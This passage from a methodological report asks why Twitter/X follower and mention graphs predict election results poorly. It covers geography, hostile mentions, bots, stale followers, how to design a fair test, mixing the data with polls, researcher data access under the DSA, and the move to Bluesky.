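Proximity here means the number of people who live closer to a user than the account she might follow, because 50 kilometres takes in far more people around Manhattan than in Montana. A user was about six times as likely to follow someone with 10,000 people in between as someone with a million in between. Living in the same state multiplied the probability of a link by four. Party mattered much less. A link between two Democrats was less than twice as likely as one between two independents. Adding geography to the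 model also reduced the tendency to follow members of one's own party by 43% for Democrats and 30% for Republicans, so some apparent party loyalty is people following others who live near them.

If people prefer to follow accounts near them, a local candidate's followers should include far more of her constituents than a random sample of Twitter users would, which is one point in favor of using the Twitter graph to forecast elections.

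But a strong preference for nearby accounts does not produce a mostly local following, because so many more people live elsewhere. The median link in the American data spans 915 kilometres. A House district has about 700,000 inhabitants in a country of some 330 million. If residents were 40 times as likely as other Americans to follow their candidate, they would still make up only about 8% of her followers:

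40 × 0.7 / (40 × 0.7 + 329.3) = 0.08

Local preference was much stronger for British candidates, who got about 30% of their mentions with a known location from their own constituencies. A constituency has about one 650th of the country's population, so residents were roughly 280 times as likely to mention the candidate as people elsewhere. Yet most of the mentions still came from outside the constituency.

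The weak role of party makes forecasting harder. If people follow accounts mainly because they are nearby, a local follower is evidence of local interest but only weak evidence of a vote. Some groups also attracted more long-distance attention. Democrats had almost twice as many followers as Republicans, and users in dense city centres had more than twice the average. A candidate in a big city could therefore have more followers than an equally popular one in the countryside.

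These results come from links among registered voters, few of whom are likely to be politicians. People may well be choosier about party when they follow a politician than when they follow a neighbour. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues found that Democrats who tweeted about the 2020 election, and the Republicans who tweeted about it most, tended more strongly to follow members of their own party.

Filtering by location would help, but only two of the forecasts Gayo-Avello reviewed limited their data to users in the relevant area. Many users give no valid location, and only about 1.5% of tweets include coordinates, according to Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues. Foreign links are less of a problem when a language is used mostly in one country. In their data, 94% of the Swedish-language tweets with coordinates came from Sweden. Location also matters less under Sweden's proportional system, where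 a party can benefit from supporters anywhere in the country.

### People link to politicians they won't vote for

Mentions cross party lines more often than follows or retweets do. This pattern appeared in the Catalan politicians' networks and in other studies that Gayo-Avello reviews. Much of a politician's prominence can therefore come from opponents who mention her.

Hostile mentions can make a politician more central on Twitter without adding support. Suppose one politician receives 10,000 mentions, 70% of them hostile, and another receives 4,000, 25% of them hostile. Each has 3,000 friendly mentions, but the first has 71% of the total. Hostility may also have raised the count for Hanif Bali, a Moderate who was the second most mentioned of the Swedish members elected in 2018. Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues suggest that his harsh rhetoric may have contributed. But the Social Democrats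 won the election, even though FOI found that they received the most criticism of any party on Twitter.

Studies of tone support the same conclusion. In one that Gayo-Avello describes, most tweets about the candidates in the 2012 Republican primaries were negative, and many of those were jokes or sarcasm. In another, Twitter users were more negative about Italian leaders in 2011 than poll respondents were.

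The evidence that people follow politicians in order to disagree with them is weaker. Gayo-Avello reports that one method of estimating people's political leanings from the politicians they follow was highly accurate for Spanish users. The method assumes that people mostly follow accounts they agree with, so it should have worked badly if many followed politicians they opposed. In the American voter data, the average Republican followed slightly more Democrats than Republicans, but this is largely because there were more Democrats on Twitter.

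People may also agree with a politician and vote for someone else. Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets from Swedish parties and their leaders, then used it to find which party's language each election tweet most resembled. The Greens had the highest share of tweets, 27.6%, but won 4.4% of the vote. The Social Democrats had 8.3% of tweets and won 28.3% of the vote. Across nine parties, the correlation between tweet share and vote share is −0.15, and the average gap is 8.4 percentage points.

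Many Swedes may have sympathised with parties that had a narrow focus but voted for broader ones. The hottest July in more than 260 years had also made the climate a prominent topic. However, a tweet that attacks Green policy may use the same words as one that praises it, so the shares measure interest in a party's issues more than sympathy with the party.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by using retweets or follows instead of mentions, or by classifying the tone of mentions, though the latter loses the advantage of not having to read the text. Neither approach would identify people who like a politician but vote for a competitor.

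### Some followers are automated or bought

Anyone can buy followers, and each adds one to a politician's in-degree. In 2018 a thousand followers cost about ten dollars and a thousand retweets about twice as much. In August 2014 the Social Democrats' official account had 25,720 more followers than the Sweden Democrats', a difference that would have cost about $260 at 2018 prices. Some politicians have bought support, including a candidate for mayor of Rome who paid for about 1,000 automated accounts with stolen profile pictures and made-up descriptions.

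Shortly before the 2018 Swedish election, *Swedish study notes surge in automated Twitter accounts* (Olsen, 2018) reported FOI's finding that the number of automated accounts, or bots, discussing politics had nearly doubled from July to August. These bots were 40% more likely than genuine accounts to express support for the Sweden Democrats. Of the automated posts that supported a party, 47% were for the Sweden Democrats and 29% for Alternative for Sweden (*Twitter bots amplify anti-immigration sentiment ahead of Swedish election*, The Local, 2018).

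FOI's complete data, which runs to the end of September, contains about a million tweets from 70,973 accounts. The agency classified only 6% of the accounts as automated, and these wrote 8% of the tweets. The number of bots rose by 167% from July to August, but the number of genuine accounts rose by 118%, so most of the surge was ordinary campaign activity.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the bots' effect on the party's share. If 47% of the bots' party support went to the Sweden Democrats, the 40% difference implies about 34% for genuine accounts. With bots writing 8% of the tweets, the party's overall share would be 35%, about one point higher than without them. The party won 17.5% of the vote, so almost all of the gap between its Twitter support and its result came from genuine users.

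Most of the bots also had no effect on the retweet graph, because they neither retweeted other accounts in the data nor received retweets from them. Nine of the ten most retweeted accounts were genuine, and Twitter had suspended the tenth. Suspended accounts formed several small clusters, each retweeting only one account, which may have been organised amplification. But FOI studied tweets, and bought followers may never tweet, so its results do not show how many of a politician's followers were fake.

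Aalto University's *Finns were reluctant to share election tweets of bots* reports that researchers found few bots, with minimal influence, in Finland's 2019 elections. The university's *Bots were not very active on Twitter during the Finnish municipal elections* gives a similar result for 2021 and reports technical limits on how well researchers can identify bots.

Those limits matter for the Swedish figures too. The main critic in *Fantastic bots and where to find them* (Svenaeus, 2020) is the German journalist Michael Kreil, who tested the popular bot-detection tool Botometer on 396 staff of a German news agency and found that it classified 142 of them as bots. FOI used its own classifier, and its definition of a bot included people who behave in an automated way.

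When bots are rare, a classifier with low error rates can still flag mostly real people. Suppose 2% of accounts are automated, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 6.7% of all accounts, and almost three-quarters of those will be real people. Svenaeus ran five detection methods on three sets of Swedish political accounts and found minor evidence that earlier research may have been flawed. He concluded that the criticism was not broad enough to discredit the whole field.

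Bots have since become harder to detect. *Nätverket Holiday* (2026), a report by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), describes a partly AI-run network of about 1,200 X accounts that targeted Sweden and several other countries in 2025 and 2026. The agency believes a state bought the network from a company in East Asia. The accounts were more than ten years old and seemed to be in Sweden, so filters based on age or location would have missed them. They wrote over 50,000 posts, comments and shares, often on both sides of the same issue, and drew replies from real users. X closed them all in the summer of 2026.

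A network like this could distort mention graphs by joining in attacks on politicians, as some of these accounts did. It would affect follower counts much less, since 1,200 accounts could add at most 1,200 followers to any politician.

### Followers accumulate over years, but votes move in weeks

A politician's follower count includes everyone who has followed her and not unfollowed. Election results depend on current preferences, which can change quickly. Because few people bother to unfollow, a party can keep most of its followers after losing many of its voters, as the Irish Labour Party did before the 2016 election.

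In an invented example, two parties' follower shares matched their vote shares at the last election. In the final month of the next campaign, a fifth of party A's voters switch to party B, but only 2% of A's followers leave and B's following grows by 5%.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes at the last election (%) | 60 | 40 |
| Followers a month before the vote | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Followers on election day | 58,800 | 42,000 |
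| Share of followers on election day (%) | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Votes (%) | 48 | 52 |

The forecast misses by 10.3 points and predicts the wrong winner, although it would have predicted the previous election perfectly. More complex scores do not solve the problem if they are computed from these old links.

The changes do point in the right direction, since A lost 1,200 followers while B gained 2,000. But A's share of followers fell by 1.7 points and its vote by 12, so the forecaster would have to know to multiply the change by about seven. She could estimate this multiplier from earlier elections if it stayed the same, but there is little reason to expect that, because a viral video can bring in thousands of followers without changing many votes.

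Pack, in *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population*, similarly argues that even if Twitter users have unusual views, their opinions may move in the same direction as everyone else's. In the British survey figures, both groups moved toward Labour between 2015 and 2017, but Twitter users moved much further. Labour's lead over the Conservatives among users grew by 21 points, from 6 to 27, while the Conservative lead among everyone else shrank by one point, from 7 to 6. A forecaster who relied on the trend among users would have expected a Labour landslide.

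The two groups probably also changed between the surveys as people joined and left Twitter, so some of the 21 points may not come from people changing their minds. A forecaster would have the same problem, because a change in who uses the platform looks the same in the graph as a change in opinion.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The table ranks the explanations by the strength of the evidence that they separate network position from votes.

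| Explanation | Evidence | Can a forecaster correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users differ from voters | Strong | Partly, if she knows the age and education of followers |
| Small parties can be well organised | Strong, but from few elections | Mostly, among politicians' own accounts |
| A few accounts produce most activity | Strong, but with few tests of its effect on forecasts | Mostly, by counting each person once per party |
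| Followers accumulate over years | Moderate | Partly, by using recent gains |
| People link to politicians they won't vote for | Moderate for mentions, weak for follows | Partly, by using retweets or follows |
| Links come from outside the constituency | Moderate | Rarely, because few users give a location |
| Followers are automated or bought | Weak | Not reliably |

The best-supported explanation is that Twitter users are unrepresentative of voters, because representative surveys compare their votes directly with other people's. The evidence that organised parties can look stronger than they are is nearly as good, since removing the Pirates' links to each other from the German graph removed most of their apparent strength. Bots have the weakest support because the best Swedish data suggests they made little difference, although bought followers could matter more in a small race where candidates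 have only a few hundred followers each.

The corrections also interfere with each other. For example, removing accounts with no known location leaves a smaller group that may be even less like the electorate. Only the corrections for repeated activity and internal party links are simple enough to apply routinely, because they need just the graph and a list of each party's politicians.

No correction can recover the opinions of voters who are not on Twitter or do not follow politics there. Reweighting assumes that these voters vote like users of similar age and education, and the graph has no data to test that assumption. Testing it would require a survey of the whole electorate, which would also measure how people intend to vote.

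## How would such a forecast be tested properly now?

To test whether the Twitter graph predicts votes, a forecaster can publish a forecast before an election and compare its errors with those of simpler forecasts. When Gayo-Avello reviewed the field in 2013, nobody had done this. About half of the 16 attempts he examined had succeeded, which he considered close to chance, since most of the elections had only two serious contenders.

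He listed six weaknesses. Researchers made their predictions after the result, skipped reasonable baselines and used crude methods to judge the tone of tweets. They also trusted every tweet, including spam, and ignored both the differences between Twitter users and voters and people's choice of whether to tweet about politics. A forecast from links doesn't need to judge tone, but the other five weaknesses apply to it, with bought followers as the equivalent of spam. In their later review, Phillips and colleagues recommended that forecasters reduce noise, correct for bias, combine different kinds of data and use what is already known about the subject.

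### Why should links follow votes?

A correlation between links and votes can have many causes, and a forecaster who doesn't know the cause can't tell whether the correlation will last until the next election. Yasseri and Bright (2015) therefore started with a theory in *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, which uses the number of people who read about each party on Wikipedia to predict election results. They assumed that voters rarely look a party up unless it is new to them or they are thinking of changing their vote. If so, page views should be a poor guide to a party's size and a better guide to its gains and losses.

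They tested this on 59 party results from the 2009 and 2014 European elections in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Italy. Their equations already included newspaper mentions and whether a party was new or in government. Adding page views from the week before the vote raised the explained variation in vote share only from 75 to 76%, but it raised the explained variation in the change in vote share since the previous election from 5 to 32%. A party whose share of its country's page views was ten points higher gained about 4 points more of the vote, or about 1.5 points more if it was new.

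These figures describe results that Yasseri and Bright already knew, and two-thirds of the change remained unexplained. They also compared the growth in views of the general article on the election with the change in turnout in 14 countries. The correlation was 0.72, but only after they left out Germany and the Czech Republic, whose figures they could not explain. Still, the prediction they drew from their theory could have failed, and the main results agreed with it.

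A similar theory for the Twitter graph might be that people follow a politician when she first interests them and then forget to unfollow her. If so, the followers a party has gained since the last election should match its change in votes better than its total following does, and new parties should gain more followers than votes. A forecaster who writes this down in advance can't switch to total followers if the gains predict the vote poorly.

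A forecaster can also test whether individual users' activity on Twitter predicts their votes. On the day of the 2008 US presidential election, a website called TwitVote asked people to declare their vote in a tweet. Gayo-Avello used these declarations to check predictions for some users whose earlier tweets he had collected. Assuming that each user would vote for the candidate they mentioned most was less accurate than guessing at random in proportion to the declared votes. A method that counted positive and negative words did better overall, but it was correct for 88.8% of the users it assigned to Obama and only 17.7% of those it assigned to McCain, and errors this uneven do not cancel out in a national total. A similar survey of followers would show whether following a politician predicts a vote equally well for each party.

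### The steps of a fair test

1. The forecaster writes down the accounts, the type of link, the measure and the rule that turns scores into vote shares. This stops her from trying many combinations and reporting the one that fits best, as could easily happen with the 55 forecasts in Tsintzou's study of Ireland. She also needs a rule for which parties to include, such as every party above 1% in the polls. Gayo-Avello found that everyone who had repeated the German tweet count elsewhere had left out minor parties, so nobody knew whether another Pirate Party would have spoiled their results.

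2. She downloads the graph on a stated date before the vote. The study of Spain's 2011 election included tweets that reacted to the result, which a forecaster could not have had. In the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed, data collection began anywhere from a week to three years before the election, and he found no good evidence for preferring any of these periods. Political scientists who forecast elections value an early forecast more than a late one. A sensible compromise would be to save the graph both a month and a week before the vote, and to say in advance which forecast is the main one.

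3. She publishes the forecast before anyone knows the result. The Swedish researchers, like everyone in Gayo-Avello's review, published afterwards. Early publication also keeps failures on the record, whereas researchers tend to leave them unpublished. Phillips and colleagues call for more studies in real time and describe one outside elections. EMBERS, a system that combines social media with news and other public data, has issued forecasts of protests in Latin America since November 2012. It anticipated 82% of the events, on average almost nine days ahead, and 69% of its warnings were correct.

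4. She measures the error in percentage points for every party. Checking only the winner can hide large mistakes, as Gayo-Avello's own study of 2008 shows. His Twitter data correctly pointed to an Obama victory, but it also had Obama winning Texas. He recommends scoring vote shares, preferably for regions as well as the whole country, because the number of seats depends on the electoral system. Seats are still worth reporting as a second score where there is a threshold. In Sweden, a party with 4.1% of the vote wins about 14 of the 349 seats, and one with 3.9% usually wins none.

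5. She compares her error with that of the last result and of the polls. Researchers who counted tweets before Singapore's 2011 election missed the parties' shares by 5.23 points on average, when assuming a repeat of the previous result would have missed by only 3.36. Singapore bans polls before elections, so a Twitter forecast would have been unusually useful there if it had worked.

6. She repeats the test in other elections without changing the method. Gayo-Avello and two colleagues applied two Twitter methods to six American races in 2010, and each method picked three of the six winners. They agreed only in Kentucky, where both were right, and in Delaware, where both were wrong. A researcher who had studied one race could have reported either method as a success. Gayo-Avello adds that the elections should differ in which groups dominate Twitter, because a method might work only where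 the platform happens to lean the same way as the voters.

### Does the graph add anything to polls?

In most countries a forecaster already has polls, so the useful question is whether the graph makes them more accurate. A simple way to find out is to mix the two:

forecast(p) = (1 − w) × poll(p) + w × network(p)

Here poll(p) is party p's share in the polls, network(p) is its share of the network scores, and w is the weight given to the network. If w is 0, the forecast uses only the polls. In an invented example, w is 0.2 and the election could end in either of two ways.

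| Party | Polls (%) | Network (%) | Mixed forecast (%) | Outcome 1 (%) | Outcome 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 42 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 34 | 33 | 36 |
| C | 25 | 40 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| **MAE of the polls** | | | | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| **MAE of the network** | | | | **8.0** | **12.0** |
| **MAE of the mixed forecast** | | | | **0.7** | **4.0** |

In outcome 1, the network is a terrible forecast by itself but still improves the polls, because they had underestimated party C and the network shifts the forecast in the right direction. In outcome 2, adding the same network doubles the error. A forecaster therefore has to estimate w from earlier elections. If she chose it after the vote, she could set it to 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the network would never appear to make the forecast worse. She could also add the previous election's result, with its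 weight estimated from earlier elections too.

Tsakalidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the EU 2014 Election Results in Multiple Countries Using Twitter*, came closer to this design than most. They collected about 1.1 million tweets about parties in Germany, the Netherlands and Greece before the European elections of May 2014, stopping two days before each country voted. For each party on each day, they calculated 11 Twitter measures, such as its share of the tweets, its share of the users and the proportion of positive tweets. They added the party's standing in the polls, filling in the days between polls with a straight line from one to the next. They then trained three algorithms on the last seven days to predict each party's standing, and averaged the three predictions to get the forecast.

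They ran the same algorithms with polls alone, which shows what Twitter contributed. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Germany | Netherlands | Greece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet counts alone | 9.13 | 2.66 | 4.29 | 5.36 |
| Average of the last week's polls | 0.69 | 2.26 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Algorithms with polls only | 0.80 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
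| Algorithms with polls and Twitter | 0.76 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| MetaPolls, a website that combines polls | 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.79 | 1.39 |

Twitter data reduced the average error by about 0.03 points, helping slightly in Germany and Greece and hurting slightly in the Netherlands. MetaPolls did equally well without the data. Most of the improvement over the last week's polls came from how the algorithms handled the polls. The tweet counts were very inaccurate in Germany, mainly because they put Alternative for Germany, a new party that won 7.1%, at 25.8%.

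Tsakalidis and colleagues also tried training periods of one to five weeks. Adding Twitter data reduced the error in 29 of 45 comparisons, and they found the improvement statistically significant. But the 45 comparisons reuse the same three elections, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate tests. Tsakalidis and colleagues wrote of their main results that they could not say with confidence whether the Twitter data had helped.

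The differences in the three countries give a rough estimate of how many elections a test would need. Using Twitter data changed the error by −0.04, +0.03 and −0.10 points, an average of −0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.065. If these figures are typical, the average gain would be twice its standard error after about 13 elections, and a test would need about 25 to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Three countries are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so the real numbers could be very different. Funding may also be hard to find, because the gain is so small.

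A new test could avoid other faults in the design. The researchers published their forecast for one country before the exit polls, which was rare at the time. But that forecast also used a fourth algorithm, which they dropped from the paper because it did badly in Greece, so the errors in the table are not exactly those of the published forecast. They also did not compare the forecast with the previous result. Each algorithm had 12 inputs and, in the main forecast, only seven days to learn from, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

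The algorithms learned to predict polls, so they also learned the polls' mistakes. In Greece, the last week's polls gave all the small parties together 8.9%, and the forecast that used Twitter data gave them 9.7%. They won 15.9%. A model trained on past election results could correct such a bias, and Tsakalidis and colleagues planned to train a model on one country's results and test it on the others.

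They used no information about links and left network measures for future work. The closest to a test of links alongside polls is a study of the Republican presidential primaries that Gayo-Avello describes. Its model used the number of tweets, retweets and followers of each candidate. The researchers fitted it to the first 90% of a series of polls and tested it on the last 10%, where it did much better than tweet counts or sentiment. However, polls change little from week to week, so a forecast that repeated the latest poll would probably have done well too. The study also tested the model against polls, not votes.

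### What data can a researcher get from X?

Academics had free access to Twitter's data through its API, the interface that lets programs request data, until the company withdrew it in 2023 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). For a time the only self-service options were subscriptions at $200 and $5,000. In April 2026 the company began charging for each item instead (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026).

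X's 2026 price list charges one cent for each follower in a downloaded list, one cent for each user profile and half a cent for each post. Simple measures are therefore cheap and complicated ones are not:

| Data | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Profiles of 1,000 politicians, with follower counts, every day for 30 days | $300 |
| Follower lists of the eight Swedish parliamentary parties, at their size in August 2014 | $1,800 |
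| The 1.1 million posts that Tsakalidis and colleagues collected | $5,400 |
| Follower lists of the 21 accounts in Steinert-Threlkeld's study | $19,000 to $42,000 |
| The followers of those accounts' followers | up to $5 million |

The cost range for the 21 accounts depends on whether X charges again for a person who follows several of them. X does not charge twice for the same item on the same day, which may cover these repeated followers. X also caps pay-per-use customers at 2 million posts a month, so the 3.4 million tweets used to study India, Pakistan and Malaysia would have taken two months to download. Larger customers negotiate their own contracts.

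At these prices, almost no outside researcher can afford to run PageRank on the full follow graph. The loss is limited, because follower counts matched or beat PageRank in several of the earlier studies. A graph restricted to politicians' own accounts is still affordable, because the links among a few hundred politicians number in the tens of thousands at most, although collecting them requires downloading the list of accounts each politician follows.

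### Access under European law

Researchers may be able to avoid these fees under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40 requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. Klinger, of the University of Amsterdam, defines these as platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. To get public data, such as posts and profiles, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. They do not have to live in the EU or belong to a university.

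X was slow to comply. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the European Commission's findings. For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications, and in May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Three part-time employees did the work. X directed rejected applicants to its paid plans and prohibited them from scraping (collecting data from web pages with a program). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, a third of it for these failures.

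On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. A researcher planning a forecast for early 2027 should not rely on free access.

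Courts have offered a faster route to X's data. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that on February 17, 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the organisation Democracy Reporting International access without quotas until the end of June, so that it could study risks to Hungary's election.

But a forecaster might not qualify. The act opens public data only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, a category that includes risks to elections. The Commission interprets it broadly and mentions political science as a relevant field. A study of whether fake accounts had inflated a candidate's position in the graph would easily qualify. Forecasting who will win is not research on a risk, though Marsh and Seiling note that it is unclear whether everything researchers produce from the data must contribute to such research.

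### Bluesky and the move away from X

Bluesky would be much easier to study than Twitter. It stores each follow as a public record that anyone can download for free, including the date it was created. A researcher can use these records to reconstruct much of the follow graph as it was on an earlier date, which on Twitter required Steinert-Threlkeld's indirect method. Unfollowing deletes the record, so the researcher would still need to save the graph before the vote.

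The politicians and voters on Bluesky are even less representative than those on Twitter were. Republicans in Congress mostly stayed on X when many Democrats moved. A graph with few Republicans can't forecast a contest between the two parties, although it might help forecast a Democratic primary. Combining data from the two platforms would require knowing how many Bluesky followers equal one follower on X, and a forecaster could only estimate that from elections held since the move.

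The move also makes new results from X hard to compare with those from 2010 or 2014. Suppose two parties each have 100 politicians on X with the same average number of followers. If 40 politicians from one party delete their accounts, its share of followers falls from 50% to 37.5%, although it has lost no votes. In a graph of links among politicians of the same party, its share of the links would fall from 50% to 26% if each politician follows the same proportion of party colleagues. Politicians who stop posting but keep their accounts can inflate their party's share, because they keep most of their followers while their supporters may be active elsewhere.

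When ordinary users leave X, estimates of past follower counts also become less accurate, because Steinert-Threlkeld's method cannot find followers who have since closed their accounts. If the people who leave come mostly from one side of politics, the method would now understate that side's followers in every earlier year. An accurate comparison needs follower counts recorded at the time.

A new test should therefore use weights estimated from elections held since the move, not from the Swedish study or other early work. Few countries hold national elections often enough for that. The next European Parliament election, due in 2029, will produce results in all 27 member states within a few days, roughly the number needed to detect a gain like the one in the 2014 forecasts. The results would not be fully independent, because the same issues and changes to X could affect many countries at once.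 The forecaster would also need to decide beforehand how to treat parties that have left X, since dropping them would remove the cases in which the method is most likely to fail.
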